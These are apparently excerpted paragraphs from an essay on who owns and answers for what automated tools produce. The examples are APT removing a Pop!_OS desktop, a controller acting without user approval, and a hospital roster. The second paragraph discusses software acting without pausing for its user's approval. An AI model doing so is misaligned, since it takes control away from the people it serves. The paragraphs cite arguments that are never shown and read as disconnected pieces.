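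The Pop!_OS user authorized the removal of his desktop by typing his consent, but he did not endorse the result. In Karnofsky's terms, APT worked as a tool until he typed the sentence and as an agent afterwards. He could have kept the desktop by refusing, but he had no option that would have given him both Steam and the desktop. In principle, he could foresee the harm and prevent it, but he may have foreseen much less than the record suggests. System76 and APT's developers both changed their software afterwards, which suggests they thought part of the problem was theirs to fix.

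The controller acts without pausing for its user's approval. Under the calculus, it isn't at fault either, because the broken assumption releases it from its obligations. That result seems wrong, probably because the calculus considers whether an assumption failed but not who made it fail. Researchers had warned about such controllers by 2008, so the developers of a synthesis tool can hardly say they couldn't have known about the problem, though a user new to the tool can.

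All four answers are consistent with saying that the user may rely on the Sudoku solution and on the roster with the Thursday rule, and that nobody endorses a roster with Ana on Thursday, a missing desktop or a trapped obstacle merely by asking for something else. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "own" in different senses. The claim that the user owns everything is mainly about endorsement, the claim about search is about who found or selected the result, and the other two are largely about who is accountable for it.

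The remaining dispute is over how much a person must have been able to foresee before they are answerable. The ward is an easy case because everybody there knew about Ana's Thursdays. If Ana had told only one colleague, who then left, the manager would still owe her a corrected roster, but it would be much harder to blame the manager for the first one.
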